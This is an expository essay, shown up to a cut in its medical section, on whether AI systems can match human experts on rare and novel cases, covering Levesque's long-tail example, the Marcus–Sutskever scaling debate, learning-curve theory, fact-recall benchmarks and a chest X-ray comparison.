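# Can AI systems match human experts on rare and novel mental tasks?

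## What the long tail is, and the two views of whether scale can cover it

The long tail of a field is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of its cases, or of what is at stake in them. A family doctor sees colds and back pain every week and any one rare disease perhaps once in a career, but there are thousands of rare diseases that doctors need to recognise. Driving, law, engineering and research have similar long tails. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work in all these fields, but they learn largely from records of past cases, which contain many examples of common cases and few or none of rare ones.

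Researchers disagree over whether AI systems can match human experts in the long tail. Some argue that a system trained on past data can only recombine pieces and patterns already in that data, and so will keep failing on rare and new cases. Others argue that scaling (more data, more computation and larger models) will close the gap.

### A trillion numbers

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist known for his work on common-sense reasoning, describes a natural way to build an intelligent machine in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, part of which Nautilus published in 2017. The builder handles the most common cases first, then the slightly less common ones, and stops after covering, say, 99.9 percent of them. Levesque says this works well for learning to walk but badly where events are long-tailed, meaning that some are extremely rare individually yet still significant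 overall.

His example is a collection of a trillion numbers whose average is 100,000. Nearly all of them are tiny, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion each, which makes the average high (1,000 × 100 trillion ÷ 1 trillion = 100,000). Someone who knows none of this tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random. The first ten draws are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. The sample mean is 12 after five draws and 100 after ten, and it stays near 100 until a value of 1 million turns up after about a thousand draws.

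| Draws so far | Largest value drawn | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 12 |
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
| about 1,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| about 1 million | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| just over 1 billion | 100 trillion | about 100,000 |

Before each of the later jumps, the estimate looked settled, and more so each time because it had held for longer. The estimate jumps because each new class of large number is 1,000 times rarer than the previous one but 10,000 times bigger, so it adds ten times as much to the mean. Even a sampler who draws a billion numbers has about a 37 percent chance of seeing none of the largest ones, because they occur on average once in a billion draws.

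Levesque then lets each number stand for the deaths in one simulated year of using a new technology. The technology would end a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, roughly the number killed in American traffic in 2012. After a billion simulated years, the average is 10,000 deaths a year, and the technology looks like a clear improvement. One more simulated year raises the average to 100,000, and the technology now looks worse than the problem.

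The example is deliberately extreme, and two of its features do not carry over to every field. Its huge numbers are a negligible fraction of the draws, so the tail matters because the stakes are high. In other fields, the tail matters because it contains many cases in total. For example, each rare disease affects few people, but many people have some rare disease. An ordinary accuracy score will pick up failures in a large tail but miss them in a tiny one, even when those failures are very serious.

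The other feature, that Levesque's numbers have no structure, matters more for AI. You can't infer from the 2s and the 54 that there is a 100 trillion, so the only way to learn of it is to draw it. By contrast, a driver who has never met an overturned lorry on a motorway can work out from everything else she knows that it is large, solid and in the way. Levesque's conclusion holds only if all of your expertise derives from sampling. Whether it applies to an AI system depends on what the system learns from its training samples.

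### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its training starts with predicting text. Engineers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that follows in the passage. This is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. For comparison, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, estimated in Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*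 (2023) that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime.

After this stage, the model continues whatever text it receives in the way that a random page of the internet might. To turn it into an assistant, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. At first the scores came from a reward function, a second network trained on human judgements of answers. Later, developers turned to problems whose answers a program can check. Sutskever described this method in a conversation with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. The model receives a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. Models trained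 this way, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are called reasoning models.

The last ingredient is the computation a model does when answering. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts, before giving its final answer. In March 2023, in an earlier interview that Patel also titled *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they had to do it silently but quite good when allowed to think out loud.

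Each stage of training treats the tail differently. In text prediction, the penalty is an average over all the data, so common passages change the weights most. In reinforcement learning, people choose the problems. Sutskever has heard that every large developer has teams creating new training tasks, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the public tests used to judge their models, perhaps unintentionally. If he is right, the training covers a rare kind of case when someone thinks of it or when it resembles a public test.

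### Four kinds of difficulty

The words "rare" and "new" cover at least four different situations, and people often cite evidence about one in an argument about another.

- A rare instance of a known kind: a minor official's birthplace, or a textbook disease that few doctors ever meet. Somebody has written the answer down, and the learner needs to have come across it or to look it up.
- A new combination of known parts. The driver knows lorries, knows motorways and knows that things tip over, but has never met a lorry lying on its side across two lanes at night.
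- A new rule. The case works in a way that no earlier one did, and the learner has to find out how, from a few examples or by trying things. A board game without its instructions is like this.
- A result that nobody has found, such as the proof of an open conjecture. There is no recorded answer to remember.

These are not ordered by difficulty. An unusual combination of familiar techniques may solve an open problem, while a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule may be easy for a child and too hard for a system trained on every textbook in print. The remedies also differ. More data or a search engine helps directly with an obscure fact, but neither helps much with a rule that no one has described.

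### The argument that models only recombine

The pessimistic argument joins Levesque's point about sampling to a claim about neural networks that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made since the 1990s. As premises it runs:

1. In many fields, kinds of case that are each rare make up a large share of the cases or of the stakes.
2. No training set contains all of them, however large it grows.
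3. A model does well on cases close to its training examples and badly on cases far from them. It does not transfer: what it learned on one kind of case does not help it with another.
4. Scaling adds examples and improves performance near them, but does not give the model the ability to transfer.
5. Therefore models will keep failing on a large share of the cases or of the stakes, whatever their scale.

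The argument depends most on its third premise, that models do not transfer what they have learned to new cases. The first two premises are also true of people, since no doctor has seen every disease and no driver has met every obstacle. If those two premises were enough, they would prove that human experts fail in the tail too. When experts do cope there, it is because they carry something over from the cases they know.

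Marcus makes the claim most bluntly in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, where he argues that current machine learning methods are bad at outliers. His example is a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, observed that the driving system had no training pictures of an overturned double trailer, whereas a person would have realised that something big was in the road. Marcus argues that the decision whether to drive into a trailer should not depend on having seen one at that angle. He thinks a driver needs a general rule against hitting large objects, and that neural networks have no good way to learn rules that general.

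His other example comes from work with the psychologist Steven Pinker on the English past tense. A speaker who hears the invented verb "to outgorbachev" can form "outgorbacheved" at once, although it sounds like no verb she knows, because the rule "add -ed" applies to any verb stem. Speakers have to learn irregular forms, such as "sang" from "sing," case by case. Marcus and Pinker concluded that the mind uses both a memory driven by similarity and a system of rules, and that networks of the time had only the memory.

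The experimental basis is Marcus (1998), *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*. Marcus trained small networks, with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, on a very simple task, copying a binary number. A network trained on all 1,024 possible inputs learned to copy them. A network trained only on even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0, failed systematically on odd ones. Given ten ones, it returned nine ones and a zero. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of examples made no difference. In a related test, he trained a network that reads word by word on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket", but the network produced "rose" or "tulip", or nothing definite.

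Marcus attributes the failure to the networks' learning algorithm, which adjusts each connection using only information available at that connection. Throughout training, the correct value for the last output digit was 0, so the connections to that digit learned to produce 0, unaffected by what the connections to the other nine digits learned about copying. He adds that the network's answer was a reasonable induction from its data, though not the one people make.

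The paper also makes a widely useful distinction between two kinds of new test case, where each case is described by a list of features. If a case is absent from the training data but all its feature values occur there, it lies inside what Marcus calls the training space, and he allows that networks can handle it. If a case has a feature value that never occurred in training, like a 1 in the last place, it lies outside. In later shorthand, networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. On this account, networks can handle new combinations of known parts but have trouble when they must grasp a rule and extend it to things the examples never included.

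Results from networks of a few dozen units are probably weaker evidence about current systems than Marcus suggests. He notes that the boundary of the training space depends on how one represents the inputs. His word-reading network had a separate unit for each word, so "blicket" activated a unit that had never been trained. A modern language model breaks an unfamiliar word into familiar fragments, so the same sentence may fall inside its training space. Marcus's proof also covered only particular designs, and he left open the possibility that an architecture with operations on variables would escape it. He does not think that bigger networks have escaped it. In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he said that language models approximate the function of how people use language, which is not the same as learning it, and pointed to newer experiments with altered problems. The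 1998 result shows that failure to transfer is possible and explains one way it arises, but only tests on large models can settle whether it persists in them.

Marcus argues separately that scaling will not help. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported "scaling laws", by which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as data, computation and model size grow. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, objects that these are observations that may stop holding, and that they measure word prediction, not comprehension. He grants that more computation at answering time will help for a while on some problems. But developers were demonstrating it mainly on mathematics and code, where they can generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that it would work well in the open-ended real world. He was writing in February 2025, early in the history of reasoning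 models, and his claims about answering-time computation are the part of his case that later evidence could most easily undermine.

### The case for scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviews four fields in which general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when search was combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, Sutton says, built-in knowledge helped in the short run, but the gains levelled off and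 it then held back further progress. He thinks researchers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computation grows.

In Sutton's view, the rule-handling machinery that Marcus wants designers to supply is one more piece of human insight that enough learning would find or replace. But his four cases are not equally good evidence about the long tail. Chess and Go have fixed, known rules, so a computer can generate any number of rare positions and find out how each one ends, which nobody can do with diseases. Sutton also wants systems that can discover as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have discovered, so his essay does not defend imitating human text as such.

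Sutskever argues that to predict the next word really well, a network must capture whatever produced the words, even though the task looks like a matter of surface statistics. His example, in the conversation that Thompson transcribed, is the last page of a detective novel, where the detective has assembled everybody and is about to name the culprit. To predict that name reliably, a reader needs to have followed the plot, the clues and the motives. He also offers a small piece of evidence. OpenAI trained a modest network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found inside it a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had designed it to. Text-only models also represent red as closer to orange than to blue.

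If this is right, the claim that models do not transfer is false, or at least becomes false as prediction improves. A model that has captured the process behind its data can apply it to a case that resembles nothing in the data. But a model can greatly lower its average penalty by predicting common passages well while capturing little of the process behind rare ones, and many detective novels can be solved by the simple rule of naming the guest nobody suspects. Similarly, Levesque's sampler did very well on typical draws.

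In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever rejected the idea that a model that learns from people can at best equal them. He argued that a network that has learned how people's characteristics produce their behaviour could work out what someone far more capable than any real person would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a stronger claim in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, that predicting what people write is harder than being a person. One reply to him accepts that the task has no ceiling at human level but disputes other parts of his reasoning. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of Mars without finding the laws of its motion. A system trained to predict Brahe's next entry would do better the more it grasped of those laws, whether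 or not Brahe ever did. The page claims only that this is possible in principle and concedes that language models were not quite there in early 2025. A note adds that models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, which counts against this example in particular.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also measured models outperforming the players they learned from. In *Transcendence*, they trained networks to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess, using only games by players below a set rating. The networks received neither the rules nor a view of the board. One network trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

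Suppose *k* players generate the data, and player *i* makes move *y* in position *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). A perfect imitator learns their average, (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). Its expected score is the average of the players' scores, so pure imitation never beats the best player here. The gain comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable option. Near zero, the model nearly always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote. If five players each find the right move 60 percent of the time and otherwise make different mistakes, the imitator is right 60 percent of the time and the vote is right every time. But if 60 percent of the moves are the *same* mistake, the vote is always wrong.

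Voting of this kind removes scattered errors, but it works only where there are voters, and it cannot supply an answer that none of them had. Zhang and colleagues' proofs assume unlimited data in which every possible input occurs with some probability, and this assumption does not hold in the long tail. Their third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its sources, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in the data. They also point out that after about move 15, almost no chess position appears in any data set. To play those positions at all, their networks must have carried something over from the positions they were trained on, so the experiment is some evidence of success on new combinations of known parts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its sources: denoising (the vote just described),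 selecting the right source's skill for each case, and generalising skills, which is the only one of the three that could produce an answer no source had.

Sutskever has since become less confident in scale. In November 2025, by then running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first, only more so. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thinks people need far fewer examples to learn a skill (they have greater sample efficiency) and learn more robustly, even in areas like mathematics and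 code that are too recent for evolution to have prepared them.

This concedes a good deal to Marcus, but not everything. Sutskever can hold both views because his 2023 argument was about what the prediction task rewards, while his 2025 remark was about what training has produced so far. He still does not support built-in symbolic rules. He thinks people are proof that a better principle of learning exists, and he thinks researchers can find it. His company is betting entirely on finding it, which is a reason to discount his pessimism about scale somewhat.

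### What each view predicts

Both sides expect scores to rise, so rising scores alone are weak evidence for either. They disagree about whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases will change, and how, and about where the improvement comes from.

| Kind of case | If models only recombine | If scale closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rare instance of a known kind | Accuracy depends on how many examples the data held; the next rarer group stays poor | Larger models need fewer examples for the same accuracy |
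| New combination of known parts | Success near familiar patterns, with sharp drops when details change | The drops shrink from one generation of models to the next |
| New rule | Failure unless developers trained on similar rules | Success without such training, after a number of trials closer to a person's |
| Result nobody has found | Successes only where known methods combine and a checker can confirm the answer | Successes that need new ideas, including where checking is hard |

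It is hard to judge whether a test case is "similar" to a model's training data. When a new model solves what an old one could not, it may have become better at transfer, or its developers may have added training on such cases. The same improvement can come from contamination, the presence of the test questions or near copies of them in the training data. The informative tests therefore compare one model on matched familiar and unfamiliar cases, use cases that did not exist when its training ended, and repeat the comparison as models grow. If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases narrows in these tests, that counts against Marcus's view. A gap that stays the same while scores on familiar cases rise counts against Sutskever's 2023 view.

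### What it means to match an expert

Experts differ, so "as good as an expert" is unclear unless the comparison is specified. Patel took it as obvious in 2025 that models beat the average human at language, mathematics and coding. Even if they do, they could still fall well short of the best specialists, and Sutskever's complaint in the same conversation about how they generalise could still be right. Comparisons are also harder to interpret when a test covers several fields. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outscore each of its sources on a mixed test when each source is good in one area and guesses elsewhere. Such a model would beat each expert overall without beating any of them in the expert's own field.

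Access to tools also changes the result. Marcus observes that language models often get large multiplications wrong, which are effectively outliers because no training set can sample them all, while a calculator never does. A model with a calculator no longer has that weakness, just as a doctor with a reference book no longer has to rely on memory for rare diseases. In a fair test, the testers have to give the model and the expert their usual aids, or give neither any, and report which they did. The same applies to time and the number of attempts.

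The comparison also depends on whether we use the mean score or the worst case. In 2023, Sutskever said that if AI had produced little economic value by 2030, the reason would be poor reliability, with people still having to check every answer. Suppose a system errs in 1 percent of cases and a specialist in 2 percent. The system has the better mean score, but if all of its errors fall in the rarest tenth of cases, it gets 10 percent of those wrong, while a specialist whose errors are evenly spread gets 2 percent of them wrong. Whether a hospital should prefer the system or the specialist depends on how much harm errors do in those rare cases.

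## Rare facts and the number of times a model has seen them

Obscure facts, such as the minor official's birthplace, are the simplest rare cases. A model can't infer the birthplace from anything else it has learned, so such facts show what more data and larger models achieve when transfer can't help.

### How fast the unseen share shrinks

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that only memorises each item it sees with the right answer, so it fails exactly when the next item is new. If item *i* appears with probability *θᵢ*, the chance of failure after *n* examples is Σ *θᵢ*(1 − *θᵢ*)^*n*, because the item must be absent from the first *n* draws and then appear in the next one.

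Suppose the item at rank *i* has probability proportional to *i*^−(1+*a*), where *a* is positive. A small *a* means a heavy tail. Words in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law, with *a* close to 0. We can then derive the unseen share in two steps.

1. After *n* examples, the learner has almost certainly met every item whose probability is well above 1/*n*, and has missed most items well below it. The boundary is at the rank *k* where *k*^−(1+*a*) is about 1/*n*, so *k* is about *n*^(1/(1+*a*)).
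2. The unseen share is roughly the total probability of everything beyond rank *k*. Adding up *i*^−(1+*a*) from *k* onwards gives about *k*^−*a*, which is *n*^−(*a*/(1+*a*)).

Halving the unseen share therefore takes 2^((1+*a*)/*a*) times as much data. With *a* = 1 that is 2² = 4 times as much, and with *a* = 0.1 it is 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how often 65,026 concepts occur in scholarly work in *Predictable Confabulations* and found a frequency exponent of 1.23, so *a* = 0.23.

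| *a* | Data needed to halve the unseen share | Unseen share after a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | about 0.09% |
| 0.23 | about 41 times | about 9% |
| 0.1 | 2,048 times | about a third |

In the last row, a million examples cover two thirds of future cases, and the learner needs another two billion examples to cover half of the rest. Levesque describes the same sampling problem, but with enormous stakes. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning and does not know whether the exponent holds outside the model. The model also assumes an endless list of items. With a finite list, the learner eventually sees every item, and its error falls faster.

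### When one example covers many cases

The calculation changes if one example can teach the learner about other items. Suppose items fall into groups, and seeing any member is enough to get the whole group right. The formula then applies to groups, and there may be far fewer groups than items. Hutter points out that this works only if the groups are fixed in advance. A real network probably forms its groups as it learns, which would change the rate.

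Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, analysed learning from data generated by a grammar. Their program starts with a label, replaces it with a pair of hidden symbols, and keeps replacing each symbol with another pair until it reaches visible tokens. With 25 symbols at each level, 25 rules for each symbol and two rounds of replacement, it can produce 390,625 different inputs. A model that only memorises has to see all of them, while a network that learns the rules needs about 15,625 examples if all rules are equally common. By the same formula, a third round raises the number of possible inputs to about 150 billion but the number of examples needed to only about 390,000.

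When some of the rules are rare and the task is to recover the label, the error eventually falls at Hutter's rate again, because the network can't parse an input that uses a rare rule until it has seen that rule often enough. But if the task is to predict the next token, as in training a language model, the long-run rate depends on the structure of the grammar and not on *a*. So Hutter's formula probably underestimates how fast models learn language in general, though it may be about right for birthplaces, where each fact is in effect its own rule.

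*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, called quanta, which it learns in order of how often they help with prediction. If these frequencies follow the power law above, and each quantum takes the same number of examples to learn, the remaining error falls as *n*^−(*a*/(1+*a*)), as in Hutter's model. If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters (weights), the error of a network with *N* parameters falls as *N*^−*a*.

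Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 small artificial tasks of varying frequency. The network's error on each task dropped abruptly at a particular scale, roughly in order from the most common task to the rarest, while its average error across tasks fell smoothly. A smooth scaling law can therefore hide rare abilities that are still entirely missing. Real language models fit this pattern less neatly. In the Pythia family of open models, predictions of most tokens improved at several different scales, which the researchers interpret as several units contributing to each prediction. The models' average error fell with an exponent of only about 0.083, so halving it would take roughly 4,200 times as many parameters, and the largest model did not fit that curve.

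Some units also cover more of the tail than others. A unit that performs addition can be used for sums that nobody has ever written down, but a stored birthplace helps with only one question. So a model could acquire most of the useful skills and still lack most of the facts.

### Why a good learner memorises

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that on long-tailed data a learner may have to memorise examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. He models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as the different species and angles in photographs of birds. In a data set of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. A single example may come from a group that makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, where remembering it will help later, or from a group so rare that it hardly matters. The learner can't tell which from one example. Since groups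 of frequency around 1/*n* add up to a sizeable share of a long tail, the learner does best to memorise all the single examples.

Feldman defines how far a learner has memorised an example by comparing training with and without it. The measure is the probability that the model gives the example its recorded label when the example was in the training data, minus that probability when it was not. His main result, in its simplest form, is

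error ≥ best possible error + *τ* × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong),

where *τ* is the expected frequency of an item, given that it has appeared exactly once. As an illustration, he takes 50,000 items with frequencies proportional to 1/*i*, and draws 50,000 examples. About 17 percent of the examples appear once. A learner that doesn't fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner, which itself makes errors about 15 percent of the time when there are ten classes.

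The proof concerns examples whose labels can't be predicted from the rest of the data, so it shows what a learner has to do when transfer fails, but not how often transfer fails. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites later experiments on images and language that support Feldman's account, but finds it unclear how well such theoretical settings apply to more typical data sets.

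Memorising an example can also help a model with cases unlike that example. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a case by a learned weight and adds up the results. They prove that it can learn the right weights for many features it has seen only once, and can then predict cases that combine several of these features, even if they never appeared together in training. Random noise in the training answers adds an error that grows with the number of rare features in the case.

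Zhou and colleagues then trained image networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest in the training data, and tested them on triples that contained a 9, most of which had never appeared in training. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results was accurate, while one that took all three images as a single input did much worse. They also added unfamiliar characters that each appeared once. Networks that processed each image separately could handle a new sum containing two of these characters, but only if they had memorised the training data.

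This is evidence that memorised rare cases can help with something new. It is weaker evidence against Marcus, because the successful network had the right structure built in. Its designers had already separated the digits, and the combining step was simple addition. Tests of combined skills address whether large language models combine what they have memorised this well.

### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a fact's rarity affects whether real language models know it. For each trivia question, they used software to search 2.1 terabytes of text and count the training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, because when the researchers read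 300 of the documents, only a third contained enough information to answer its question, and another 27 percent contained some of it.

Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000.

The researchers checked in two ways whether questions about rare things are just harder. On a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best where there were fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and was poor both times on questions that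 had few. This suggests that the models answer accurately because of the documents themselves.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" argues that more data would probably not help much, because different collections of web text cover the same facts in similar proportions. Larger models did better, but the gains were slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ parameters for competitive accuracy, a thousand times fewer. Such estimates can't be precise, because they extend the trend far beyond the models tested and assume that larger models would learn facts in the same way.

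### Why size helps with rare facts

A larger network can learn more than a smaller one from the same ten documents containing a fact. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how much the network retains between one appearance and the next. In small artificial networks, they withheld a rare task for long stretches (1,280 steps in one case) and then reintroduced it. Narrow networks learned a little each time, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote the relevant weights. Wide networks kept more of what they had learned and built on it at the next appearance.

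Huang and colleagues argue that tasks compete for space in a network. A wide network can fit the common tasks almost perfectly, so those tasks then produce only small changes to the weights, whereas in a narrow network they keep producing larger ones. The narrow network retains a rare feature only if its usefulness, meaning its frequency multiplied by its strength, exceeds that of the least useful common feature the network has room for. A network below the critical size will not learn the rare task even from unlimited data in the same proportions. The researchers then mixed invented tasks, at set frequencies, into the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

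Models may also need to see a fact fewer times to learn it later in training. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models needed fewer presentations to memorise rarer sequences, which they tended to meet later. In 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. The largest one-layer models could memorise a new sequence after seeing it once. If large language models behave the same way, Michaud and colleagues' assumption that every fact takes the same number of examples is too pessimistic.

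### Recall from memory in 2026

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models released up to June 2026 on facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. A question might ask for the founding year of an obscure museum, or for a little-cited computer scientist's specialism and one real paper or co-author. Li wrote 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity according to which of six reference models could answer them. The last tier contains the questions that even the strongest reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got wrong.

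GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5 percent. On the second-rarest tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for GPT-5. On the rarest tier, the best models scored only about 22 to 28 percent, and Li thinks some of that was guesswork. The overall score gives each tier equal weight, although the world surely contains far more obscure facts than famous ones. So GPT-5.5 can probably recall much less than 82.6 percent of everything people have recorded.

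Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by about 16 percentage points. Release date made almost no difference once Li controlled for size. Li cites an estimate that models' general capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, yet a 2026 model recalled about as many obscure facts as a 2023 model of the same size. Reasoning before answering added 2.3 points on average but did not help on the rarest tier of facts. These results partly support the case for scale, since larger models recall rarer facts. They also suggest that better training methods have not been a substitute for size in recalling facts.

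The individual scores warrant some caution. Li, the sole author, works at a company, Pine AI. He counts refusals as wrong answers, which penalises cautious models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 percent, down from 73.5 percent for the older Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to the newer model's more frequent refusals.

To measure how much models invent, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Software then compared each title, author, year, journal and identifier with online databases. Reference quality rose with model size and with the number of publications on the topic. Together, the two explained 60 percent of the variation in quality among 16 open models. Within the Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised the quality score by about 0.22 on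 a scale from 0 to 1. Across families, ten times as many publications on the topic raised it by about 0.08.

The models gave at least one reference for all but two of the 912 requests, and only one of those two was a refusal. The instructions asked for the list with no commentary, which probably discouraged models from admitting ignorance. But training also encourages invention. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a model can often lower its prediction penalty by predicting a typical continuation instead of the rare, true one. For example, "peasant" is a likely guess for the occupation of someone born in eighteenth-century France. These confident inventions, which researchers call hallucinations, therefore depend both on which facts a model has stored and on whether its developers have trained it to say when it doesn't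 know.

### What search solves and what it leaves

Smith and colleagues tested what models could recall from memory, as did Li, so their results understate what an assistant with a search engine can do. In their 2022 work, Kandpal and colleagues gave models of up to 20 billion parameters the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and questions with few relevant documents became easier than those with many, as they had been for people. When the researchers replaced that passage with the top three results of an ordinary keyword search, the models still did better than from memory at every level of rarity, with the largest gains on rare facts. The search engine was only slightly worse at finding rarer facts.

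Search removes most of the problem that Hutter's formula describes, at least for recorded facts. A model that can search needs to find only one page containing a fact, rather than see the fact hundreds of times in its training data, and the page can be newer than the model. Adding search also costs much less than building a model with 10¹⁵ parameters. But Kandpal and colleagues tested it under favourable conditions, using questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

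Records of obscure facts are less reliable outside an encyclopedia. Li checked obscure facts from Wikidata, a public database, against other web sources, and for some kinds of question between a third and nearly half of the candidates failed. He also removed 89 of his 1,400 finished questions, mostly because two researchers shared a name or several things shared a label. A search for an obscure person may return a page about somebody else, and a model that has no information about either person is unlikely to detect the mistake.

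Badhe and colleagues count practical and tacit knowledge as part of the long tail, such as the steps by which specialists reach a diagnosis or how a legal procedure works in practice. Documents cover this knowledge only sparsely, and experts pick up much of it on the job. Neither search nor a larger collection of text can supply what nobody has written down, although a model might infer some of it from what it has learned.

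Even when an answer is written down, finding it requires knowing what to look for. The question about Dante's birthplace includes the name to search for, but a doctor seeing a patient with a rash and a fever can look up the right rare disease only after she suspects it.

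## Rare diseases and difficult scans

Medicine allows a fairly direct comparison of doctors and AI models on rare cases, because both can read the same cases and hospitals know roughly how common each disease is. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said we should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, argued in 2019 that radiologists would stay relevant because they know about the many rare diseases.

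### Ranking chest X-rays

Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, tested Langlotz's claim on chest X-rays. They used readings by 227 radiologists who worked without AI help. Each radiologist read 30 to 120 of the 324 cases from Stanford's hospital and estimated the probability that the patient had each of 79 pathologies (abnormal findings, such as a collapsed lung).

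The researchers compared these estimates with those of two programs. CheXpert learned from 224,316 X-rays labeled for 12 pathologies. CheXzero learned without such labels, from more than 377,000 X-rays and radiologists' 227,000 reports on them. This is called self-supervised learning because the training signal comes from the data itself, in this case from the pairing of each image with its report. To test for a pathology, CheXzero compares the X-ray with two phrases, one asserting the pathology and one denying it, and scores which fits the image better. Users can therefore test for any pathology they can describe.

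For many of these findings, no definitive test exists, so the researchers took the average estimate of a panel of chest specialists as the truth. They then calculated each reader's concordance with the panel:

*C* = Pr(*pᵢ* > *pⱼ* | *p̄ᵢ* > *p̄ⱼ*),

where *pᵢ* is the reader's probability for case *i* and *p̄ᵢ* is the panel's. In other words, take two X-rays that the panel ranks differently for some pathology, and ask how often the reader ranks them in the same order. A tie counts as half, so a reader who guesses, or who gives every patient the same probability, scores 0.5. Perfect agreement scores 1.

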